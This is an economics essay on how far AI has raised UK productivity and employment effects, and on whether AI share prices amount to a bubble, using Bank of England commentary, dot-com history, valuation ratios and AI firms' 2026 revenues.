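Firms on the Decision Maker Panel put the overall effect of AI on their employment so far at close to zero. The Bank's Agents, who talk to businesses around the country, heard that AI was making firms less likely to hire people or replace those who left, but not much more likely to dismiss anyone. The Bank gave no count of these conversations, and the Agents' contacts are not a random sample, so the finding does not show how common this pattern is.

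A firm that wants fewer staff has a reason to start by hiring less, because this avoids redundancy payments. If 30 of its 200 employees leave in a year and it replaces only 20, it shrinks by 5%. The people who would have got the other ten jobs, many of them young, lose out. A small effect of this kind could also fit the panel's answer of "close to zero", particularly if other firms were hiring people to work on AI.

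The wider labour market shows the same pattern. The day after the Zurich lecture, Clare Lombardelli, the Bank's deputy governor for monetary policy, gave a speech called "The low-gear labour market". Norman (2026), in *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'*, reported that she warned the jobs market was "stuck in low gear" because employers were curbing recruitment. Young people made up about 40% of the unemployed, according to Financial News' *Lombardelli says UK jobs market is cooling through weak hiring, not firing* (2026).

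Her speech does not prove that AI is taking entry-level jobs. Shops, pubs and restaurants employ a lot of young people and use little AI, and increases in the minimum wage and National Insurance can explain weak hiring there. The Bank thinks the effect of the National Insurance increase is now fading, which allows a rough test. If hiring recovers in pubs but not in offices, AI becomes a more plausible cause of the weakness in offices.

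The panel expects the extra 0.9 points of productivity growth to come about equally from slower employment growth and faster output growth. On that forecast, AI would raise these firms' output by only about 0.45% a year. The rest of the benefit to Britain would depend on whether the people they did not hire found useful work elsewhere.

### Why the gains may come late

Optimists have a respectable answer to all this, which is that big technologies have often taken decades to show up in productivity.

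The classic account is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David, written when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. David looked at how factories had adopted electricity. In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. At first, owners who bought an electric motor often used it to replace the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but little else.

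The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shafts, switch one off without stopping the others, and put up lighter single-storey buildings. But these changes meant redesigning the factory, and few owners wanted to abandon a building that still worked. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until the early 1920s, about 40 years after the first public power stations opened. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the new motors.

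Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) described this pattern more precisely in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Firms that adopt a major technology have to retrain staff and redesign how they work. This takes time and money now and creates valuable know-how, but official statistics mostly do not count that know-how as output.

Take a law firm that produces 100 contracts in 100 hours. One year it spends 10 of those hours reorganising its work around AI, and produces only 90 contracts. Measured productivity falls by 10%. A better measure would be

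(Y + Z) / L

where Y is the contracts, Z is the value of the new way of working and L is hours. If Z is worth as much as the 10 missing contracts, true productivity has not changed. The next year the firm produces 115 contracts in 100 hours. Official productivity leaps by 28%, although the firm is really only 15% better than when it began. Plotted over time, the measured figures dip and then climb, like a J.

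The Bank found that AI's contribution to growth so far comes mostly from developing and installing the technology. This fits the early part of a J-curve, but it would also fit an expensive fad. The J-curve theory can explain why figures are disappointing today, but it cannot by itself show that better ones are coming. British figures also do not show the dip the theory predicts, since measured productivity has been rising. The end of labour hoarding could be hiding a dip, but that is a guess.

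### Does AI spread faster than electricity?

The comparison with factories may be too pessimistic. AI needs huge data centres, but its customers do not have to build them. A law firm can subscribe to an AI service and use it the same day on computers it already owns. The share of British businesses using AI rose from 9% to 23% in two years, much faster than electric motors spread. AI can also help firms install it, for instance by writing the software that connects it to their old systems.

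Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) respond to this kind of optimism in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the day after Bailey's lecture. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they claim that changes in people and organisations, more than model capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. Even if a better model arrives overnight, a hospital or law firm still has to decide who checks the model's work, who is liable for its mistakes and what junior staff should now do.

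They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a client may not find out for years whether a consultant's advice was good. Gains should therefore come to programming before consulting or much legal work, and a boom in programming would be a poor guide to the rest of business services.

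The British evidence so far supports their view more than the idea that better models raise productivity by themselves. The Agents increasingly hear of real gains, but at firms that use AI "proficiently and at sufficient scale". In the European study, firms that trained their staff gained more. However, the economy may be able to change without old organisations changing. Much of the gain from electricity came from new factories. If new law firms built around AI take customers from established ones, output per hour could rise faster than one would expect from the older partners' habits.

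### When the data could show it

The disagreement is about whether output per hour rises faster in the firms and industries that use AI most. National productivity figures are not enough to tell, because labour hoarding, wage costs and noise all affect them. A fairer test would compare the change in productivity growth in AI-heavy industries such as programming, law and accounting with the change in industries such as hotels and shops. So far productivity growth has picked up in both groups.

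Better figures for this test should be available in early 2027. The ONS intends to publish industry figures up to 2024 on the new method by then, in February according to the Bank of England. Taylor expects the next quarterly release, scheduled for 4 March 2027, to include an industry breakdown. Even with these figures, some services will be hard to measure. If AI lets an accountant give better advice for the same fee, official output may not rise.

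A larger effect would become visible sooner. If AI adds 0.9 points a year to national productivity growth, as firms expect, and most of the gain falls on industries that produce a third of the country's output, productivity growth in those industries should rise by nearly three points a year. That would be hard to miss by 2028, even allowing for revisions to the data. If AI continues to add only 0.1 or 0.2 points nationally, the same industries would gain about half a point a year, and economists could still disagree in 2030 about whether AI was having an effect.

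## How an AI share-price bubble could form and burst

Economists may need until 2028 or later to measure how much AI raises productivity, but investors must price AI companies now. In Zurich, Bailey listed four dangers: investors may expect too much profit from AI, expect it too soon, or price every rival as a winner, and the public may lose trust in AI. He left open whether a bubble had already formed, saying "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science", EconoTimes reported.

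### The four routes in numbers

Take an asset that pays its owner £10 a year for ever, starting next year. If investors want to earn 8% a year, they will pay

£10 / 0.08 = £125

because £10 is 8% of £125. This is the textbook formula for a share, D / (r − g), with no growth, and r is also called the discount rate. Such a simple asset is enough to compare Bailey's four routes.

If investors overestimate the returns and get only £8 a year, the asset is worth £8 / 0.08 = £100, and anyone who paid £125 has lost a fifth of their money. This could happen even if AI works well. For example, competition might force AI companies to cut their prices, so that most of the benefit goes to their customers.

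Now suppose AI succeeds completely and every payment is the full £10, but the payments start five years late. The asset is worth

£125 / 1.08⁵ ≈ £85

The delay costs investors 32%, more than they would lose if the payments were permanently cut by a fifth. Bailey gave electricity as an example of a late payoff, EconoTimes reported. Factories took decades to get most of the benefit from it. In his Sheffield speech in May, Bailey (2026) had also said that gains from AI might take time and depend on complementary innovation. AI investors have an extra reason to fear a delay, because chips bought five years too early will be out of date when the customers arrive, whereas a railway built five years too early would still be usable.

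Investors can also lose money when AI succeeds if they price every rival as a winner. Suppose five firms compete for a market that only one will win, and the winner earns the £10 a year. Together the firms are worth £125, so if their chances are equal, each is worth £25. If investors pay £125 for each firm, they spend £625 in total and lose 80% of it. Each investor could have a decent argument for the firm they bought, so the mistake only becomes obvious when somebody adds up the prices.

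This example assumes that only one firm can win. If the market is big enough for all five firms to earn £10 a year, £125 each is the right price. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for example, have all made large profits from cloud computing at the same time. Bailey's remark that "Everybody is currently priced to be a winner", which City AM reported, is therefore a claim about competition, and someone who thinks AI will transform the economy could still agree with him.

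Finally, prices could fall if the public loses trust in AI. Investors might worry about boycotts or sudden bans and demand 10% a year instead of 8%. The asset would then be worth £10 / 0.10 = £100, even though it had not missed a payment. Bailey thought distrust could affect prices until authorities and businesses had dealt with its causes, so the damage need not be permanent. The size of the fall depends heavily on how quickly investors expect trust to return. If they expect to demand 10% for only three years and then go back to 8%, the asset is worth about £119, a loss of 5% instead of 20%.

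| What goes wrong | Value of the £125 asset | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments are £8 instead of £10 | £100 | 20% |
| Payments start five years late | £85 | 32% |
| One of five equally likely firms wins, and investors priced all five as winners | £25 | 80% |
| Investors demand 10% instead of 8% | £100 | 20% |

The routes can also combine. If the payments are £8, start five years late and investors demand a 10% return, the asset is worth about £50, a loss of 60% from three mistakes that each look fairly modest. The three would probably tend to occur together, because a company that keeps missing its profit targets gives investors reasons to lower their forecasts, push them back and demand a higher return for the risk.

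### Netscape and the dot-com crash

Bailey's example of a winner that failed is Netscape. In October he told the BBC that Netscape, not Google, was the first market leader in internet search and that it no longer exists, Dina reported. He was slightly wrong about the product, since Netscape made a web browser and the early leaders in search were companies such as Yahoo and AltaVista. But his point still holds, because most of those companies also lost out to Google.

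Netscape started in 1994, and its browser soon dominated the early web. On 9 August 1995 it sold shares to the public at $28 each. They closed that day at $58.25, which valued the 16-month-old company, which had no profits, at about $2.9bn. Microsoft released its own browser, Internet Explorer, the same month and later gave it away with Windows. Within about three years Netscape had lost its lead. The internet company AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998 and stopped supporting the browser in 2008, when far more people were browsing the web than in 1995.

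Netscape is a poor example of investors losing money, though. AOL bought it with shares worth about $4.2bn when the companies announced the deal and about $10bn when they completed it in March 1999. Anyone who had bought Netscape shares on the first day of trading and sold when the deal was completed did well. Investors who kept the AOL shares lost money. AOL merged with the media group Time Warner in 2001, and the combined company lost nearly $99bn in 2002, mostly because it wrote down the value of businesses it had bought.

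The wider dot-com crash is better evidence. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the American exchange where most technology companies listed, peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000 and fell 78% to a low of 1,114 on 9 October 2002. Webull's *The S&P 500 Is Flashing an Ominous Warning* attributes the long decline to a growing realisation that many internet businesses had no workable way to make lasting profits. The index did not regain its peak until 2015. Over those 15 years the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half to well over 80%. Many people who had correctly predicted that the internet would bring sweeping change still lost most of their money.

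Different companies failed their investors in different ways:

- **Pets.com**, which sold pet supplies online, listed in February 2000 and announced that it was closing in November. People do now buy pet food on the internet, but from other companies.
- **Amazon** was a real winner whose shares fell from about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in the autumn of 2001. They took until 2009 to recover. An investor who wanted 8% a year would have needed a price of about $230 by then, so even buying the right company was a bad investment for ten years.
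- **Cisco** sold the equipment that carries internet traffic. It remained profitable for most of the next 25 years and roughly tripled its annual sales, but its shares did not close above their March 2000 peak until December 2025. Investors had simply paid too much.

Google, which won in search, did not sell shares to the public until August 2004. An ordinary investor who foresaw in 1999 that search would be enormously profitable could not have bought its shares. Investors who buy shares in all the leading AI companies, believing that one of them must win, could likewise miss the eventual winner.

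### How rising prices feed on themselves

A wrong forecast can make a share too expensive, but a bubble also needs something that keeps pushing the price up. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, describes several possible sources of that pressure. Part of the rise in share prices was a reasonably healthy response to good news about profits. But ordinary savers were also putting money into funds that buy the rising shares, and hedge funds, which invest for wealthy clients and institutions, were buying with much more borrowed money than before.

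The report also mentions rapid growth in leveraged exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy like a share and which use borrowing or similar contracts to multiply the market's daily movements. Suppose a fund has £100m of its investors' money and promises to double the market's daily gains and losses, so it holds £200m of shares. If the market rises by 10%, the shares are worth £220m and the investors' money grows to £120m. To keep its promise the next day, the fund needs £240m of shares, so it buys another £20m. If the market falls by 10%, the shares are worth £180m and the investors have £80m left, so the fund must sell £20m of shares to get down to £160m.

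The fund therefore buys because prices have risen and sells because they have fallen, and its managers need no opinion about AI. One such fund makes little difference, but many of them would strengthen both a boom and a crash. Hedge funds that have borrowed money can also end up selling because prices have fallen, since their lenders may demand repayment when the shares lose value.

AI companies may also add to the momentum by investing in each other. In his August letter as chair of the Financial Stability Board, Bailey wrote that borrowing was "interacting with high valuations and market concentration" and singled out this cross-investment, according to a Sky News story carried by Manx Radio. For example, if a chipmaker invests £1bn in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports £1bn of extra sales. If investors value the chipmaker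 at ten times its sales, its market value rises by £10bn, even though no outside customer has paid anything.

This arrangement is not dishonest, and the developer may well use the chips to win paying customers. But if those customers do not appear, the developer stops ordering chips, and the chipmaker loses sales at the same time as its stake in the developer loses value.

The Bank of England thinks share prices could fall if investors came to expect less from AI, and that borrowing and many investors holding similar positions might then make the fall worse. A little bad news could be enough to start it if enough people had been buying only because prices were rising. US technology shares sold off on 5 November, four days before Bailey spoke, but a sell-off can happen without a bubble.

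### What the valuation measures show

The simplest measure is the price-earnings ratio, which divides a share's price by the company's yearly profit per share. Profits can vary a lot from year to year, so the economist Robert Shiller popularised a steadier version, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE. It divides the price by average profits per share over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. Analysts usually calculate it for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies.

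CAPE reached 40.91 in July 2026, its highest since August 2000, according to The Motley Fool (2026). Its median since 2000 is roughly 27 and its average since the 1870s is 17. July's figure was about 7% below the record of 44.19, set in November 1999. EMARKETER's *The S&P 500's AI-Driven Market Valuations Exceed 1929 Pre-Crash Levels* (2026) bases its comparison with 1929 on Shiller's data.

Two other measures have figures from October 2025:

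| Measure | Reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE, S&P 500 | 40.91 (July 2026) | Median of about 27 since 2000 |
| Price relative to expected profits, Nasdaq 100 | 28 (October 2025) | Ten-year average of 23 |
| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | Close to 30% (October 2025) | Highest in 50 years |

The figures for the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, come from Insurance Journal (2025), and those for concentration come from the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025). They are over a year old, but the committee's July report found that valuations had become more stretched on some measures since December and some indices more concentrated. Last December, British shares were also close to their "most stretched" since the 2008 crisis, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

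The CAPE ratio for American shares, which compares prices with average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, is about 50% above its median since 2000. The ratio of technology share prices to expected profits is only about 22% above its ten-year average. The indices and dates differ, but much of the gap arises because CAPE uses past profits and the other ratio uses forecasts.

CAPE compares share prices with average profits over the past ten years, so it can make fast-growing companies look too expensive. If a company's profits have grown by 20% a year for ten years, their ten-year average is about half the latest figure. A share priced at 20 times the latest profits, which is not an extreme price, would then have a CAPE of about 40. A high CAPE can therefore mean that investors are paying too much, or just that profits have recently grown a lot.

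The forward-looking ratio avoids this problem but has a worse one, because it is only as accurate as the profit forecasts it uses. If technology companies' profits turn out 20% lower than analysts expect, a share that seemed to cost 28 times profits really cost 35 times. In a bubble the forecasts are too high, so the ratio is least reliable then and makes shares look better value than they are. The Bank of England calls the long-term forecasts behind AI shares "highly uncertain". They will come true only if companies finish building the infrastructure, lenders keep lending and customers adopt AI quickly enough. AI companies' actual revenues are a better guide than any of these ratios to whether that is happening.

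Concentration shows how much the index depends on a few companies. If five companies make up 30% of the index and their shares fall by 40%, the index falls by 12% even if the other shares do not move, which is enough for a correction. A pension saver who believes her money is spread across 500 companies therefore has a fairly large share of it in five. But concentration does not show that those five are overpriced. If they also earned 30% of the index's total profits, their share of the index would be ordinary.

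The comparison with 2000 is less alarming than it sounds, mainly because valuations can easily keep rising after they pass a historical record. CAPE overtook its 1929 peak in 1997 and then rose for more than two years. Since the early 1990s it has been below its long-run average for only a few months, after the 2008 crash (Fortune, 2024). Anyone who waited for shares to become cheap by that standard would have missed most of the gains of the past three decades.

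Fortune also gives a more recent example of a partly false alarm. In November 2021, CAPE was at its highest since 2000. Shares fell by about a quarter during 2022, but by September 2024 the S&P 500 was 21% higher than in November 2021. An investor who sold in November 2021 and bought back a year later would have benefited, but one who stayed out would have missed the gain. CAPE has a reasonable record of indicating whether returns over the next ten years will be good or poor, but it is almost no help in predicting the next twelve months.

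### People who say the bubble is already here

Some commentators are more certain than Bailey. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, Roger McNamee (2026), a technology investor who once put money into Google and Facebook, writes that a "real, and dangerous, financial bubble" is building. He thinks AI makes errors, leaves young people with fewer skills and, above all, threatens global financial stability.

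Researchers have already measured gains from AI in customer support and at European firms, so citing its errors as evidence that it is not worth much is the weaker case for a bubble. AI companies can make useful products and still lose their investors' money, as the internet companies did.

The economics writer Duncan Weldon (2026) argues from history instead. *Is the AI bubble about to go “pop”* points out that new technologies have often brought great excitement, massive investment and then economic disaster, and Weldon sees no sign that this time is different. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s fits this pattern well. Railway shares lost well over half their value between 1845 and 1850, although the country got a network that people still use.

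This is the better argument because it explains why a successful technology would disappoint its investors. The excitement that raises share prices also makes it cheap to raise money, so every company builds at once. Suppose customers will need 100 data centres and each of five companies expects to win 40% of the business. Each builds 40, making 200, and half stand empty. The owners then cut their prices to attract customers, and even the best-run company earns less than it planned. Something like this happened to the companies that laid fibre-optic cable around 2000. Most of the cable lay unused for years, and many of its owners went bankrupt. The Bank of England has described the pace of AI investment as "unprecedented historically", which is worrying if this argument is right.

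Even so, this does not establish that a bubble exists now. People remember the booms that ended in disaster more than the ones that didn't, so any estimate of how often booms end badly has to count both. Companies spent enormous sums on cloud computing in the 2010s, for example, and most of the big spenders made a lot of money.

### Can anyone identify a bubble in advance?

Economists have argued for decades about whether bubbles exist in any useful sense. Eugene Fama and Robert Shiller, who shared a Nobel prize in 2013, disagree on the question.

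Fama argues that if investors could tell a share was going to fall, they would sell it immediately, and the price would fall then. The price should therefore already reflect what people know, and a crash should come as a surprise. On this view, somebody who paid £125 for the asset and later received £8 a year was unlucky, and calling the £125 a bubble is hindsight unless investors could have known about the £8 beforehand.

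Shiller replies that share prices vary far more than the dividends that are supposed to justify them, and that high prices relative to past profits have tended to precede poor returns over the next decade. Fama accepts that returns vary, but not that this shows investors are making a mistake. They may be willing to accept a lower return at some times than at others. If they are content with 6% instead of 8%, the asset paying £10 a year is worth £167. Its later returns will be poor, as Shiller's measure would predict, but they will be the returns investors agreed to accept.

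The dispute over bubbles has lasted so long mainly because nobody can observe the right discount rate. An economist has to assume one to show that a price is too high, so any test for a bubble also tests that assumption.

The weakest part of Fama's case is probably the claim that well-informed investors would push prices back down. To profit from a fall, a trader can borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. Suppose she does this at £125, correctly believing that the shares are worth £85. If the price doubles to £250 before it collapses, she is down £125 a share, and her lenders may force her to buy the shares back at a loss before the price falls. Many traders who see a bubble will sensibly stay out of it, or buy shares and plan to sell before it bursts.

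Central bankers also struggle with timing. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. CAPE was about 28, close to its median since 2000. The S&P 500 then doubled in a little over three years, and it was still slightly above its level on the day of the speech when the crash reached its bottom in October 2002.

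In a 2019 paper, *Bubbles for Fama*, Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You counted how often booms in an industry's share prices were followed by crashes. They searched American data since the 1920s for industries whose share prices had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the wider market by a similar margin. They found 40 cases. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

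Average returns after the booms were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed, so Fama is right that a boom alone is not a reason to sell. But the chance of losing 40% was roughly one in two, which is much higher than normal. The researchers also found that crashes were more likely when prices had been volatile, when the rise had been speeding up and when companies in the industry had been issuing a lot of new shares. This suggests that investors have some ability to spot bubbles, though not precisely, and 40 cases is a small sample for identifying several warning signs at once.

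The result also helps to explain why officials looking at the same market can disagree. In October 2025 the Bank of England compared American valuations with the peak of the dot-com bubble, describing how far prices could fall. The same week Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, judged what kind of boom it was. She warned against "thinking all bubbles are financial" and said she did not see many signs of a financial one, according to Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* (2025).

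Bailey has kept to the Bank's approach. In November 2025 he told reporters there could be an AI bubble and that it was also "perfectly consistent" for AI to be the next big source of productivity growth, according to Reuters. By October 2026 he was saying there could be "some correction of asset prices at some point". He gave no date, which an investor would need to profit from the warning. A supervisor can still test whether banks could survive a 40% fall in technology shares without knowing when it might happen or thinking it more likely than not.

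## The case that AI share prices are justified

Investors, unlike supervisors, have to decide whether AI shares are overpriced. Nouriel Roubini, an economist famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, thinks AI is not a bubble. In *The AI boom is not a bubble*, Roubini (2026) accepts that AI companies' financing of each other is a valid worry, but argues that people have exaggerated the danger. He published this in early December, after a correction in American shares, so a rising market alone doesn't explain his optimism.

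Roubini has been optimistic all year. In January he expected AI to help raise American economic growth to as much as 4% by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026). In September he denied that there was a bubble, citing the scale of technology companies' investment and the productivity gains he expects from it, according to 卜's *“末日博士”鲁比尼：AI并非泡沫* ("Dr Doom Roubini: AI is not a bubble"). He chairs a consultancy, Roubini Macro Associates, but has less at stake than the banks that sell AI companies' shares.

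Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, is more hesitant. He said in a conversation published in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026) that he would not be surprised if AI were a bubble, but that he did not trust his judgement enough to act on it. In April 2017 he had called Tesla a bubble because investors valued it above Ford and General Motors, although it made about a hundredth as many cars. Tesla's shares have since risen by about 2,000%.

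Optimists argue that AI share prices are justified mainly because the biggest spenders are very profitable, AI revenue is growing fast, the models keep improving, and customers want more computing power than companies can supply. All four claims are largely true, so the dispute is about whether they justify the prices.

### The biggest spenders' profits

In October 2025, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell pointed out that today's highly valued companies have earnings, unlike many companies in the dot-com boom. They are also spending far more than those companies did. The quarterly figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except Microsoft's, which is from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

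| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $51.4bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | $720–740bn |

The total was 84% higher than a year earlier. Alphabet still reported an operating profit of $40.6bn for the quarter, up 30%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investment, was minus $9.1bn.

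Both figures are correct, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. If a company pays $600 for a server it expects to use for six years, its cash falls by $600 immediately, but its profit falls by only $100 a year. This yearly charge is called depreciation. During a building boom, profits are therefore much higher than free cash flow. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62bn in the year to September, down from $209bn a year earlier.

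These companies' large profits show that they could absorb losses on AI, but not that their AI spending is profitable. Google Cloud, which rents out computing and AI models, made only about 27% of Alphabet's operating profit, and most of the rest came from older businesses such as search advertising. AI might even damage those businesses. Growth in search revenue slowed from 17% to 12% in the third quarter, below the 15% analysts had expected, and some investors feared that people were using AI models instead of search. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day.

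The cloud figures are better evidence for the optimists. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7bn, and its operating profit tripled from $3.6bn to $11.1bn. A rough test is to compare that increase with what Alphabet is spending. If investors want to earn 8% a year on the $200bn or so that Alphabet is investing in 2026, it needs

8% × $200bn = $16bn

of extra profit a year, after depreciation. Google Cloud's profit has already risen by $7.5bn a quarter, or about $30bn a year.

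Alphabet passes this test comfortably, though the test is generous. Much of the equipment it bought this year is not yet running, so depreciation on it has hardly begun to reduce profits, and some of the cloud customers are AI developers spending their investors' money. But Alphabet would still pass unless the result were wrong by nearly half. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, also grew quickly, by 48%. Amazon is a harder case because, although demand for its cloud services remained strong, its free cash flow fell from $14.8bn to minus $42.4bn over the past year.

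The economist Menzie Chinn noted in Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) that by late November share prices had also fallen a long way relative to expected profits, particularly at seven large technology companies that include these four. American shares were still very expensive relative to the past ten years' profits.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

The two leading independent AI developers have no search engine or online shop to pay for their mistakes, so their own customers matter more.

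| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0bn | about $10bn |
| Operating loss | $0.6bn | $13.5bn |
| Share of operating costs covered by revenue | 97% | about 43% |

Anthropic's revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of this revenue came from charges based on how much text and other data its models processed, and a smaller part from subscriptions. That is encouraging, because people rarely keep paying by the unit for something they don't use. But revenue could also fall quickly, because customers can cut their use without cancelling a contract.

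Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter. It fell back into loss in the third quarter after spending $5bn on short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without that spending it would have made more than $4bn, though it would probably have had to turn customers away. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reports a much larger loss of $42bn in 2025. Most of that cannot have come from running the business, because Anthropic's total operating losses since it was founded are smaller than OpenAI's in the third quarter alone.

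Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, wrote that OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters. But at the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50bn, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so a good or bad month can distort it. *OpenAI被困在增长里* ("OpenAI is trapped in growth"; 虎嗅网, 2026) reported that in October OpenAI had expected to reach at least $70bn by the end of the year.

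OpenAI also expects to use up $45bn of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130bn, so it is not about to run out. But its costs depend on rapid growth, and it had planned to grow by 40% in three months, so two months without growth are worrying.

The most likely explanation is competition. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released in November, and business customers have been choosing Anthropic. If so, people still want AI, but OpenAI is losing business to a competitor. That would support Bailey's warning about pricing everybody as a winner more than his warning that AI's returns might disappoint. But Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so a wider slowdown is also possible.

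### Better models and lower prices

Revenue can keep growing if AI takes on work that it could not do before. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often people judge their work to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, the day of Bailey's lecture, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

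An example shows why such a rise could matter more to revenue than it might appear. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $600 for a project. She can first let an AI agent try, which costs $20 for the AI and $100 of her time to check the result. If the agent fails, she hires the freelancer anyway. On average, trying the agent gains her

success rate × $600 − $120

At 2.5% she loses $105 per project, so she doesn't bother. At 21% she gains $6, and at 41.3% she gains $128. Demand for AI could therefore stay close to zero for years and then rise sharply once the models pass a threshold, in this case 20%. A customer could also have a strong reason to buy one company's model and almost none to buy its rival's, if only the first has passed the threshold.

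The AI company's revenue is $20, though, not the client's $128, and competition may prevent it from charging more. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If prices fall that fast, customers have to buy about 13 times as much of the same AI each year to keep revenue level.

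Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold even as costs fell rapidly, because people found new uses for AI and moved to better models, which cost more. Optimists can reasonably expect lower prices to lead to more uses, such as checking every contract a firm has signed instead of a sample. But this helps developers' profits only while customers keep wanting the newest models.

Furman doubts that most of them will. He compared AI to cars that used to go at 200 miles an hour and now go at 1,000, which is wonderful for racing drivers but makes no difference to most people. He also said that customers can easily switch between AI models, unlike users of a social network, who would leave their friends behind if they switched.

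Chinese companies make the problem worse for American developers by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are only months behind the leading American models. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor are among the American companies using Chinese models, according to a congressional report described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). Amazon also released an open model in December.

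Free models limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge for ordinary work. They threaten Amazon, Microsoft and Google less, because a company that downloads a free model still needs computers to run it and often rents them from one of the three. The case for high share prices is therefore stronger for the big cloud companies than for the model developers.

### Computing shortages and circular deals

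In late October Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts: "We still have demand that exceeds supply". She has an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports her. Anthropic would probably not have spent $5bn on short-term computing if it could easily have got enough through its ordinary contracts. Microsoft also cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5bn because suppliers were late delivering capacity, rather than because it wanted less.

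A shortage is a good sign for investors only if the buyers can keep paying. Some of the biggest buyers are AI developers that buy chips or computing from their own investors. Amazon and Google, for example, own stakes in Anthropic and supply it with computing. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, raises the same worry about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, and the neocloud CoreWeave.

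The share of costs that revenue covers gives a rough idea of how serious the problem of circular financing is. In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all of its running costs, so it needed little of its investors' money to buy computing. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs, and the rest had to come from investors or savings. Circular financing is therefore a much greater concern at OpenAI, and if its revenue stays flat while investors lose patience, its suppliers will lose some sales. On 4 December, as news of OpenAI's flat revenue spread, CoreWeave's shares fell by 12% and Nvidia's by 8%, though Nvidia was also in trouble over a Senate hearing the day before.

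Anthropic's position looks less comfortable over the longer term. Rijo reports that it has committed to buying $895.4bn of computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can manage this if its revenue keeps multiplying, but otherwise cloud companies may never make some of the sales they are now building for.

Stakes in other companies also make profits harder to interpret. Alphabet's net profit fell by 24% in the third quarter even though its operating profit rose by 30%, mainly because its shareholdings lost $8.7bn after gaining $10.7bn a year earlier. When such shareholdings gain value, net profit makes a company's own business look more successful than it is. Operating profit is a better guide because it excludes these gains and losses, but it still includes sales to companies in which the seller has invested.

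### How long the chips last

The companies' profits also depend on how long they expect their equipment to last. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. If nearly all of its capital expenditure was on technical infrastructure, it was buying this equipment at a rate of about $134bn a year.

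Depreciating one year's purchases over six years costs about $22bn a year. If they really last only three years, the cost is $45bn a year. The difference of about $22bn equals 14% of Alphabet's operating profit at the third-quarter rate. After three years of buying at the same pace, the difference would reach $67bn a year.

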